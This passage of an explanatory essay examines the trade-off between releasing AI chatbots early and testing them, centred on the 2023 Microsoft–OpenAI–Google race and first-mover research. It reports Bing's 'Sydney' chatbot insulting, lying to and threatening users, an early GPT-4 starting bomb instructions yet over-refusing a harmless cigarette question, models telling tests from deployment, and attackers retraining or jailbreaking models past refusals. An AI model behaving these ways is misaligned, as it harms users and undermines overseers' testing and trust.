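# Releasing AI models early: first-mover advantage against the risks of haste

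## What is a company weighing when it decides how soon to release a model?

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide when to release it, to how many people, and under what restrictions. Releasing early can bring a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from entering a market before rivals. It also leaves less time to test the model, train out bad behaviour and build protections. This trade-off drew wide attention in early 2023, when Microsoft, OpenAI and Google competed to release chatbots, and it recurs with each new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, warned that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk.

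### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. The developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. At that point it does not reliably do what a person asks.

A second stage of training deals with behaviour. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a retrained version of its language model GPT-3 that it announced in January 2022. OpenAI first collected a few tens of thousands of answers that people had written to the kinds of request its customers sent, and trained the model to imitate them. Reviewers then compared pairs of the model's answers and picked the better one. From those choices OpenAI built a scoring program that estimates which answer a person would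 prefer, and it adjusted the model to earn higher scores. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The last layer of safeguards is outside the model. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said that safety also depends on how a company deploys a model. It committed to reviewing customers' applications before they went live, filtering unsafe output and monitoring for misuse. Behavioural training, filters, usage limits and monitoring together make up a model's safeguards.

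Without the later steps, a model may not follow even a simple request. Kahn reported that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might well reply with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained why in the Axios article *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the two models have the same architecture and differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data.

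The second stage, fine-tuning, needs little computing. It took OpenAI less than 2% of the computing and data used in the first stage, and the people who rated the results preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But fine-tuning does take human work and time. GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, finished its training in August 2022, and the company released it in March 2023. OpenAI (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Technical Report* that in between, more than 50 outside experts tried to provoke the model into dangerous or false answers, a practice known as red-teaming, and the company used what they found to retrain it. A company in a hurry can find most of its time savings by shortening this interval.

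It is less certain how much a longer wait before release improves safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models can increasingly distinguish a test from real deployment. Safeguards that pass their tests can also fail against a determined user. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

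### Raw access is a matter of degree

People sometimes describe an early release as giving the public the "raw" model. Here, "raw" means that the model has had little training in how to behave and has few filters and usage limits. A model can have little of one of these and a lot of another, so there is no clear line between a raw model and a finished product.

OpenAI compared the launch version of GPT-4 with an early, intermediate version that could follow instructions but had minimal safety measures. The early version began to set out general steps for making a bomb, yet it declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes because cigarettes are harmful. The launch version refused the first request and answered the second. Too little training in behaviour can therefore make a model too strict as well as too lax. OpenAI picked these examples by hand, so they do not show how common either fault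 was. It also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with forbidden requests. OpenAI left the raw model out of the comparison because its outside experts had found that version hard to work with.

The public chatbots of 2023 also had some safeguards at release. When OpenAI (2022) opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview", it had already trained the model on human feedback and added an external filter that could warn about or block some unsafe content. The company expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. People inside and outside OpenAI also monitored content, as Semafor reported in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old school moderation techniques*. A fair question about any of these launches is whether the safeguards were good enough for the number of people who would be using the product.

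### The range of release choices

Timing is only part of the decision, because a company can release a model to some people long before others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A company launching a chatbot has five main choices, some of which involve an application programming interface (API) or the model's weights. Programmers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's output, and anyone who has them can run the model.

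| Release choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Almost everything | Secrets or weights that leak |
| Limited release | Chosen testers, a waiting list or a capped number of users | Who has access, and to which version | What testers have copied or passed on |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone, through the developer's app or website | The model, filters and limits, for all users at once | Harm already done, first impressions, what rivals have learned |
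| Access for programmers, with fewer safeguards | Customers who build the model into their own products | Customers' access, usage limits, the versions on offer | Harm done through customers' products |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only future versions | The release itself |

In the first four rows, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, so if something goes wrong the company can close accounts, tighten a filter or go back to an older version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary plans for managing AI risk often assume these powers. But the company can't reverse what a user has already done based on a wrong answer.

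A limited release lets a developer see how a small group uses a model before many people have it, and sometimes lets the developer choose who benefits first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser before the model reached the public in 2026. Attackers with the same model could have looked for the same flaws. But the model can leak during a limited release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, Solaiman notes.

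Programmers often get a rawer version of a model than the public app offers. After OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its API customers, for example, they could still choose the older GPT-3, which had none of the new training. However, the model's developer can track what API customers do and limit how fast they send requests, which is one reason Solaiman considers API access suitable for outside research.

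A company that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it can't undo publication. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Customers who wanted the safeguards built into OpenAI's own products would sometimes have to add them themselves. Tse and colleagues explain that a fix works only if the people running copies choose to install it, and that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They also describe the benefits of openness: outsiders can inspect the model, and a hospital or a small firm can run it without sending its data elsewhere. The largest models need costly hardware, which limits both beneficial and harmful use.

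A company can widen access to a model far more easily than it can narrow it, so a cautious first release keeps later options open. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 on its own servers, then offered API access seven months later. Landolt and colleagues count the earnings and position a company gives up by waiting as the opportunity cost of delay. The size of that cost depends on how much the company would gain by going first.

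### What counts as a gain, and for whom

A company can "win" an early launch by gaining attention, lasting market share or profit, and it may get one without the others. Heavy press coverage and a rush of sign-ups may fade when a rival launches something better. Lasting market share is harder to get. A company has it if, years later and after rivals have caught up technically, it still holds more of the market than it would have held by entering second. Only this fits the strict meaning of first-mover advantage. Even a company that keeps many users can lose money on them, particularly if they pay nothing.

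In *First-mover advantage comes with risks for Microsoft, Ford, Tesla* (Axios, February 2023), Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said a company could gain market share by going first, "but you need to ask whether the market share is durable." Apart from market share, Gordon said, going first can make a company look innovative, and the company may learn something that followers do not know. OpenAI gave learning from users as a reason for opening ChatGPT when it did, under a policy it calls iterative deployment. But Gordon also noted that large, established companies may have the resources to let another company go first and then overtake it.

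The harms of an early release also fall on different groups. Users may act on a false answer or come away distressed from a conversation, and people who never used the product may be harmed too, such as someone defrauded with a message that a chatbot helped to write. The company can lose people's trust, face lawsuits or have to pay to withdraw a feature. A launch can also push rivals to release sooner than they would have chosen, with less testing, and the resulting harm may come from a product that the first company did not make.

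The gains and costs of an early release appear at different speeds. Attention and embarrassment both come within days and are easy to measure, so people who judge a launch after one month mostly weigh those two. Lasting market share takes years to show, as does the harm from steady misuse or from short testing becoming common across the industry.

They also land in different accounts. Economists call an effect that a company's decision has on others, and that does not enter its own books, an externality. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a single company with no rivals would choose the same launch date as a planner who cared about everyone. The company pays for only part of the harm an unsafe model does, namely its legal liability. It also collects only part of the good a safe model does, because users get value beyond what they pay. Write H for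 the total harm, L for the company's liability, S for the users' surplus value and P for the company's profit. The two choices agree when

(H − L) / L = S / P.

A company's incentives on when to release a model match society's when it bears the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. For example, if a safe model would earn its maker $20 million and give users another $80 million of value, the maker keeps a fifth of the benefit. If an unsafe model would do $500 million of harm, the incentives match when the maker is liable for a fifth of that, or $100 million. If courts would charge it only $25 million, it will tend to release too early for everyone else's good, while a charge of $250 million will tend to make it wait too long and delay a product that would benefit users.

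The same launch can therefore be right for the company but wrong for society, or the reverse, and users' interests may align with either. A free chatbot that makes frequent errors may help a careful user but harm someone who follows its medical advice, whatever its effect on the maker's share price. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model and prevent further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot on the developer's own servers but false for downloadable weights, so releasing weights early carries more risk than the paper's formula accounts for.

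Rivals complicate the decision further. Even a company that paid in full for every harm its own chatbot caused would have no reason to take into account that its launch had led rivals to shorten their testing. If being first is worth a great deal, each company has reason to fear being second, and all of them may launch earlier than any would want to if they could agree on a date. Choi and colleagues call that outcome a race to the bottom.

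## What happened when Microsoft, OpenAI and Google raced to release chatbots in 2023?

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but decided not to open it to the public. Three people who knew about the process told The New York Times that Google thought Meena too risky to release (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, April 2023, reprinted by Communications Today). In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model. The company praised the model's versatility but warned that people could misuse it and that it could mimic and amplify biased, hateful or misleading information.

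Google researchers built a writing assistant on LaMDA and invited several authors to test it, including the novelist Robin Sloan. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Sloan soon found the assistant of little use, though some of the writers liked it as a research tool. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told O'Brien that the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls." He did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way in that.

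Google also had a business reason for caution, since it depends largely on search advertising. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine." Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, reports that some product and engineering staff blamed Google's slowness on its public commitment to ethics. One former employee said that engineers could hardly get access to Google's most advanced models and often started by playing with other companies' models.

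In 2020 Google also blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, on the abusive and discriminatory language that large models could produce. It pushed both out within months. It is hard to say how much of Google's restraint came from concern for the public and how much from bureaucracy and fear for its reputation.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022, apparently without its managers consulting the board. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified about the launch in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis has close ties to Musk, as she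 works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. The complaint was also about how managers had treated the board, not about whether the chatbot was dangerous.

ChatGPT quickly became popular, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by April 2023. At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk." Gizmodo's account of the meeting contrasted Google with small start-ups that had little to lose. The executives' argument was reasonable, since the same mistake does more damage to a famous company than to an unknown one.

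Before Christmas, Google changed its whole agenda in nine days. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) tells how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, called in four employees one Friday in December. They had spent weeks preparing for a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discuss the safety of Google's products. Walker told them to make new slides, because Pichai had decided to get a range of AI products ready immediately.

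Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the council's meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she said Walker told the executives that AI was the company's priority and then said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

Google's leaders called the situation a "code red" and now accepted more risk. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment." Google scores products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. At a meeting in December, Gennai said that products would still need 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% could be enough on "fairness," Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. In January, The Philadelphia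 Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms.

Gennai's remarks and the "green lane" were advice and proposals. They are good evidence that Google was ready to lower its standards, but they do not show how its chatbot scored when it was released three months later.

### Bard, the new Bing and the share price

On Monday 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA. Google opened it to selected testers and promised a public release within weeks. On Tuesday Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chat feature that used OpenAI's technology. Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being the first to offer conversational answers in search. In *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, Nicholas Gordon (2023) reported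 that Google employees later complained that their company had rushed its announcement to come out a day before Microsoft's.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was open about wanting to provoke Google. A few hours after the event, he spoke to Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, for *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. He called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped Microsoft's innovation would bring it out to show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added.

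The interview also shows why Microsoft had less to fear from a launch than Google did. Bing was already profitable, with revenue of about $11 billion a year, but it had a very small share of the market. Nadella explained that any user Bing won would add to its profit, while the market leader would have to protect all its users and margin. Patel asked whether a small share also let Microsoft take legal and regulatory risks that Google could not. Nadella said he did not approach it that way. Later in 2023 he called his challenge to Google "exuberance," according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

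One of the sample answers in Google's publicity for Bard was wrong. Asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about, Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, just before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. Bove (2023), in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell from $108 to about $99 by midday. The company lost about $100 billion in market value.

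Investors had reasons besides Bard's factual error to sell Alphabet shares, which lost $100 billion in value. *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), a Reuters report published by The EastAfrican, also mentioned that Google's Paris event had failed to impress investors. Google did not say how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine, while Microsoft had said the day before that a version of Bing with ChatGPT functions was already available to the public. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said that Google had fallen "asleep" on putting the technology into search and had then rushed its announcement.

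Olson (2023) noted in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that Microsoft's shares rose 3% on the same day. This suggests investors were more worried about Google's position in search than about the astronomy error itself. The error probably mattered because it seemed to confirm that Google was behind and in a hurry, though nobody can tell how much of the $100 billion loss came from each worry.

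Alphabet's shares had gained 15% since the start of the year, so after falling 8% or 9% they were still about 5% above their starting price. King Lip, a strategist at Baker Avenue Wealth Management, thought the concerns might be overblown because Bing was still far behind Google in search. The fall in market value took no cash from the company, but shareholders who sold that day got less for their shares, and Google's managers could hardly ignore it.

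Google could easily have caught the mistake with a web search before putting the answer in an advertisement. In the same week that it advertised Bard's answers, a Google spokesperson said that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that the company was beginning such a process that week with outside testers.

Microsoft's demonstration had more errors than Google's advertisement, but people took longer to notice them. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked a part of the demonstration in which Bing's chatbot summarised the clothing company Gap's latest earnings report. Nicholas Gordon described the results on 15 February, eight days after the event. The chatbot gave Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9%, when Gap had reported 3.9%. It gave the company's sales forecast as growth in the low double digits, when Gap expected a decline. It also got the operating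 margin of a rival, Lululemon, wrong. CNN found that the chatbot sometimes cited sources that did not contain the information it attributed to them.

An investor who relied on those figures could have lost money, so the errors were more serious than a mistake about a telescope. Microsoft replied that it expected the system to make mistakes during the preview and that users' feedback would help improve it. Investors treated Microsoft more gently partly because of timing, since its shares had risen a week before Brereton's findings became news. Microsoft also had less to lose in search. Investors who saw AI as a threat to Google's main business had no similar reason to mark down Microsoft over Bing's unreliable new feature.

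A few days after the fall, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated to announce a rival to ChatGPT because of such errors. Pichai and Dean had made much the same argument in December, and Google's own advertisement had now given it some support. At a company meeting on 2 March, employees pressed Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, about their AI plans, after what Mollman (2023) described as a "demoralizing" demonstration.

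### "Sydney" and the limits on Bing

Microsoft first gave the new Bing to a small but growing group of users. Nadella told Patel that the company had connected the model to Bing's search results, and that filters would catch harmful or biased content. He would not say whether the model was GPT-4, only that it was larger and newer than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft has since said that it first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, so Bing's users were trying a version of the model the month before OpenAI released it under its own name.

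The new Bing soon behaved in ways that Microsoft had not intended. According to Business Today (2023), it insulted users, lied to them, sulked and claimed to identify its enemies. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that it threatened people and told them about its consciousness. New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published disturbing conversations in which the chatbot called itself "Sydney," which was Microsoft's internal code name for the product, according to Semafor.

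Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that the chatbot's trouble tended to come after long conversations. A plausible explanation is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. In a short exchange, it is mostly continuing Microsoft's instructions and the user's question. After a long argument, it has pages of argument to continue, which makes a hostile or dramatic reply more likely. A test made up mainly of single questions would miss this kind of fault.

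Microsoft responded before the end of February by limiting each conversation to five turns. The limit made the chatbot much less useful for follow-up questions, which were supposed to set it apart from ordinary search. Business Today reported in June that Microsoft had needed several months to get the chatbot to hold long conversations without outbursts, and that it still often gave incorrect answers.

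The same article cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. If the report is right, OpenAI had doubts about the timing, even though it had launched its own chatbot just over two months before Microsoft's. It may also have had a competitive motive for advising patience, because ChatGPT and Bing competed for users.

### The earlier test in India

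Microsoft had received complaints of this kind before the launch. It had tested a chatbot in India, and Semafor found a post on a Microsoft forum from a user there who said the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product the complaint was about. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* dated one such post, about rude replies from "Sidney," to 23 November 2022.

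That was a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Microsoft was already testing a chatbot when the public race began. Nadella told Patel that he first saw OpenAI's new model in the summer of 2022 and thought then that it would change search. ChatGPT's success may have affected when Microsoft launched, but it did not give Microsoft the idea.

Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." He later acknowledged that his team seemed to have missed some cases. A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the lessons had informed the new Bing. These statements suggest that Microsoft did not pay enough attention to feedback from its tests. A limited release protects the wider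 public only if someone reads the testers' feedback and has the authority to act on it.

People close to the events disagree about whether anyone reviewed the Indian test for safety beforehand. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, and GPT-4 was among the models it reviewed. In a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that this process had failed in India.

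Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had been told Microsoft lacked the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this at the time, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

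Neither statement settles the matter. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Shaw was speaking for the accused company. The forum posts show that a Microsoft chatbot with a similar name was behaving badly in India in November 2022, but a code name can stay the same through several versions of a model. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" also seems slightly inconsistent with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the board first had another name. It is more certain that Microsoft had a review process, which did not prevent the early complaints or the trouble in February.

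### Objections inside both companies

Google continued preparing Bard during February and March. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed, according to Bloomberg's account in Insurance Journal. Other employees who tested the chatbot shortly before its release reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Internal testing had found dangerous faults while Google could still delay the release.

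In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google block the launch. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled the reviewers' risk evaluation. According to Communications Today, The New York Times' sources said that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks.

Gennai disputed parts of both accounts. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch. But she did not deny that the reviewers had advised against the launch. She said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to recommend whether to proceed.

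That reply shows that calling Bard an "experiment" lowered the public's expectations and also changed the role of Google's reviewers, who went from advising for or against a release to listing risks for other people to weigh. An experiment normally has few participants and a plan for stopping. Google did open Bard to only some users at first, on 21 March, and said that guardrails, disclaimers and continued training made the chatbot safer. But it also said that it would soon add generative AI to its search engine, which has a far larger audience.

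Google's review system had gaps even before the company shortened its reviews. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from those for research papers, some Google Cloud business and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. In January, Google had also laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programs, as part of about 12,000 job cuts. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in those teams. Some employees believed that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, thought the pressure from OpenAI had some benefits.

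The New York Times reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned about the technology behind its planned chatbot around May 2022. They feared it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that sometimes gave false answers. Three people said the ethics experts on the project could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems, and five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines.

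Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. She also said that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. That measure did not prevent the errors about Gap, where the chatbot had the right document and still got the figures wrong.

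Microsoft was meanwhile breaking up one of its largest technology ethics teams. It moved most of the team's members to other groups in October 2022, and the few who remained joined daily meetings with the staff racing to launch Bing. After the launch, the team recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot, believe its wrong answers or mistake it for a human. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in mid-March. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

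Both newspapers relied heavily on current and former employees, many of them anonymous, and people with objections are more likely to call a reporter than people without them. But the companies' replies confirm enough to take the reports seriously. Google accepted that staff had debated whether to release Bard and said it limited the launch because of those debates. Neither company claimed that its reviewers had been unanimous.

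By the end of March, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders, including Elon Musk, had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI, and Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT. Earlier that month, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, had written to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that the company could fix later. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, the first company with a product wins in the long term simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks."

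## Why would being first to the public be worth anything?

Schillace's claim that the first company with a product wins in the long term was standard business advice decades before ChatGPT. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), business schools taught it and consultants promoted it in the 1970s and early 1980s. A firm that opened a new market was supposed to lock in its customers and stay ahead permanently.

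*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the research and describes three main ways a pioneer can gain. It can build a technological lead, through experience or by winning a patent race. It can secure scarce assets before its rivals do, such as raw materials or, for an AI company, chips and experienced researchers. It can also benefit from switching costs, which are what buyers lose in money, effort or stored data when they move to a rival.

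Latecomers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A technological shift can give them a chance to enter the market, and the pioneer may be too inflexible to respond.

Chatbots provide examples of this free-riding. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Google researchers helped to invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI was first to turn it into a popular product. Companies can also learn from each other's mistakes. After Microsoft's trouble with "Sydney," every other developer knew to test long conversations without having had the same trouble themselves.

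In the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, Lieberman (2010) added network effects as a fourth source of advantage. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. He argued that a pioneer cannot keep its lead unless its market has at least one of the four. Social networks have strong network effects, but Asoni and colleagues argue that chatbots mostly lack them, because a person talking to a chatbot gains little from other people using it.

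Lieberman also thought that the best strategy depends on the company. Like Erik Gordon, he thought a large firm could let others experiment first, because its marketing, distribution and money let it enter quickly once the market starts to grow. A start-up has none of these and may do better by going first. This fits what happened in 2022 and 2023 fairly well, since OpenAI was the start-up and Google the large firm that had waited. Microsoft, which Lieberman mentions as a common example of a "fast follower," was a large firm that moved early, but it had a small share of search and little to lose there.

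### Counting the pioneers that failed

For a long time the evidence seemed to favour pioneers. Many studies used a large database called PIMS, in which firms reported on their own businesses. Pioneers in that database had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out serious flaws in these data. The database included only surviving firms, so it left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. It also relied on one person at each firm to say whether the firm had been a pioneer. By these reports, 52% of firms were pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. Employees of a successful firm may sincerely believe that it was first, even if it wasn't.

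Golder and Tellis used historical records instead. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books, and looked for accounts written when each market was new. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, even if another had invented it. This changed which brand counted as the pioneer in many categories. Miller Lite had a reputation as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years earlier. Apple entered the personal computer market after a company called MITS.

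For 36 of the categories, they could compare the pioneer with the "early leader," the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers in the PIMS surveys | Pioneers in historical records | Early leaders in historical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

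Failed pioneers explain about half of the gap between the two estimates of pioneers' market share. The 19 pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, and the 17 that failed had none, which brings the average for all 36 down to 10%. Golder and Tellis attributed the rest of the gap mainly to surveys that had mistaken later entrants for pioneers. Early leaders closely resemble the "pioneers" in the surveys, but they entered an average of 13 years after the real pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War.

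Golder and Tellis chose two of their three product groups in ways that should have favoured pioneers, such as by including famous ones, so an unlucky choice of markets probably doesn't explain their results. But the comparison with early leaders is somewhat unfair to pioneers, because a firm counts as an early leader only once it has done well, and the study does not report how often ordinary followers failed. With about ten brands per category, the average brand could have held at most about 10% of its market, and pioneers may have done about as well as a typical entrant. The study also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that failed after several years without competition may still have made money.

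A 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that being first reduced long-run profits on average. But *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods, found that surviving pioneers had a greater lead when they had the market to themselves for longer, and that second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate that lead. OpenAI had the market to itself only briefly, because Microsoft presented the new Bing ten weeks after ChatGPT came out and Google opened Bard six weeks after that.

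ChatGPT was not strictly a pioneer, because Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020. In Golder and Tellis's terms, ChatGPT is closer to an early leader, which would make its prospects much better than a typical pioneer's. They thought early leaders did well more because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it than because of when they entered. The typical pioneer of a postwar market led for only five years, and ChatGPT turned four in November 2026.

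### How fast the technology and the market change

In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in Harvard Business Review that companies that enter a market first do better when both the market and the technology evolve slowly. They developed the idea for researchers in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007). An unsigned article on the business news site Zawya (2005) sets out the same scheme, with four combinations of slow or fast change in the market and the technology.

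| | The market grows slowly | The market grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology changes slowly** | Best chance of a lasting lead (Hoover's vacuum cleaners) | Lasting lead possible for a firm with large resources (Sony's Walkman) |
| **The technology changes quickly** | Years of losses, and an advantage only for firms with very deep pockets | Pioneer highly vulnerable (Netscape's web browser) |

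Rivals find it hard to offer anything much better than the pioneer does when technology changes slowly, but the pioneer's head start in knowledge soon loses its value if change is rapid. A fast-growing market also brings in more customers than a small pioneer can serve, leaving the rest to later entrants.

The article presents Sony and Gillette as successful first movers, but Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic sold a personal stereo nine years before the Walkman, and that the Star safety razor came 27 years before Gillette's. These cases may instead show that a strong company can do well by entering a market that others have opened.

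AI chatbots belong in the bottom right of the table. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Asoni and colleagues report that by autumn 2024 many other models had matched or beaten it on a widely used test of general knowledge. The market was also growing quickly. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Apptopia that the chatbot market grew by 152% in the year to January 2026.

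European phone companies that pioneered second-generation (2G) networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when third-generation networks arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review. A new generation of AI models could give competitors a similar opening, and new generations of models come much more often than new phone networks.

On this account, an early release gives a company a lead that lasts until the next important improvement. Even a temporary lead could be worth having. Netscape produced enormous gains for its shareholders before Microsoft overtook it, and a company could use its lead to build something more durable. But the scheme doesn't define how fast counts as "fast," and conditions can change. Apptopia's Adam Blacker told Kantrowitz that the chatbot market was "flattening a bit." If growth slows while the technology keeps moving, AI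 would shift to the bottom left of the table, where a firm mainly needs enough money to outlast the losses.

### Learning from users

One common argument for releasing early is that it starts a data feedback loop, in which more users provide more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. If this loop is strong, a small early lead could grow until no rival can catch up.

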